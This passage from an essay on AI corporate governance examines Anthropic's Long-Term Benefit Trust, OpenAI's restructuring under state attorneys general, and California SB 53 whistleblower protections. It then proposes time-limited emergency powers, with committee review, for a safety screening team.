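AI companies have also created bodies to hold them to their missions. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, compares these structures at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She argues that building AI costs so much that all the companies depend on investors, and that despite their different legal forms they resolve every tension "in favor of financial interest". A reader can test this claim by looking for cases where one of these bodies used its power and the company lost something as a result.

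Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. The original plan was for them to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it, according to Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. This keeps investors from packing the trust, but it gives the company some influence over who supervises it, and nobody outside has a vote.

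The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or forcing Anthropic to reverse a decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It had to consult the trust first, but it is unclear whether the trustees objected. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without its consent, so trustees who opposed the company too often might have risked losing those powers. This does not prove that the trust is weak, because directors may well avoid proposals they expect it to reject.

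A trust like this has particular trouble detecting drift. Under the 2023 design, it was entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A merger would qualify, but a team lowering a classifier's threshold would not, and neither would any of the next ten steps. To catch drift, trustees would need something like access to the screening team's log, or a reviewer who reports to them directly.

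OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but its legal right to remove the chief executive had little effect without the employees' support.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were more successful. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it said that the non-profit would stay in control. The agreements of October 2025 attached conditions to the restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a safety committee that can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

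This is the best example of a check that changed what an AI company did, and it counts against the strong form of Lévesque's claim. But OpenAI still got most of what it wanted from the restructuring. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, and people who supervise a company they also direct are likely to share its framing, whatever their legal duties. The chair of the safety committee did not sit on the company's board, and the agreements required one more director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year.

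Unlike the companies' own bodies, the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI could neither dismiss them nor hire their staff away overnight. But their leverage was greatest while OpenAI needed something from them. An attorney general who now wants to object to a small change would have to start a dispute over it.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits on military use is also hard to explain by financial interest alone, since the company lost government business. However, its executives made that decision, so the case is little evidence of whether the trust makes any difference. Lévesque's scepticism on that point seems justified so far.

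### Who can safely report a problem?

California's SB 53 protects some of the people who could tell a board about problems. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the person who made a report each month what is being done about it, and brief senior officers and directors every quarter.

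SB 53's whistleblower protection works much better for employees who report weakened safety limits than for those who report safety work that has grown beyond its mandate. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so an employee who reports a skipped test is reporting a violation. A member of the screening team who raises concerns about the files on users is not reporting a catastrophe, and the thirty-day limit is an internal rule that may not appear in any published framework. Other laws might protect that person if the files broke privacy law, but probably not if the team had only exceeded what the committee allowed. SB 53 would not protect a salesman who reported a dangerous shortcut, because assessing such risks isn't his job.

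It is too early to know how often people use the law, because the attorney general's first annual summary of reports is not due until 2027. Before the law existed, the most effective disclosures went to the press. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents about the agreements that kept former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, and within about a week OpenAI told them it would not enforce those terms. But that disclosure required somebody to risk a great deal of money, and most drift would never make a news story. An internal channel to the board is more useful for small matters, provided the board answers.

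### When a new danger can't wait

Safety staff could fairly object that these checks would slow them down, since new dangers can appear between committee meetings. A team that needs permission for every change may spend its time on forms, or decide that an unfamiliar threat is somebody else's responsibility. Officials trained to respect the exact limits of their office can end up like those who refused Balchen his citizenship. A limit is a bad one if it makes the team wait until Tuesday to respond to someone assembling a recipe for a pathogen on a Saturday night.

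The best reply is to let the team act at once, for a short time and on the record, and to have someone else make the lasting decision. British surveillance law works this way. A judge must normally approve a warrant to intercept communications before it takes effect. In an urgent case, a minister can issue one alone, but a judge has to review it within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the judge can order any material collected under it to be destroyed.

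For the screening team, the committee could write a similar power into the mandate. Two named people, at least one of them outside the team, could approve an extension by phone. The log would record the evidence, the limit affected and when the extension ends, perhaps seventy-two hours later. The committee would hear about the extension the next morning, and only the committee could renew it. Without a renewal, the team would restore the account and delete the stored data. After a third extension of the same kind within three months, the committee would have to decide whether to change the mandate. Product staff who want to suspend a safety limit for an important launch should have to follow the same procedure.

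Time limits like this can fail if the people they bind also decide when they apply. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president sixty days to fight without authorisation from Congress, and thirty more to withdraw. When the limit arrived during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. A mandate should therefore start the time limit at an event nobody can dispute, such as the team suspending an account.

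Some actions, like calling the police, can't lapse or be undone the way an account suspension can. For these, the mandate could require stronger evidence, such as a credible threat to somebody's life, and require the caller to tell the committee the same night.
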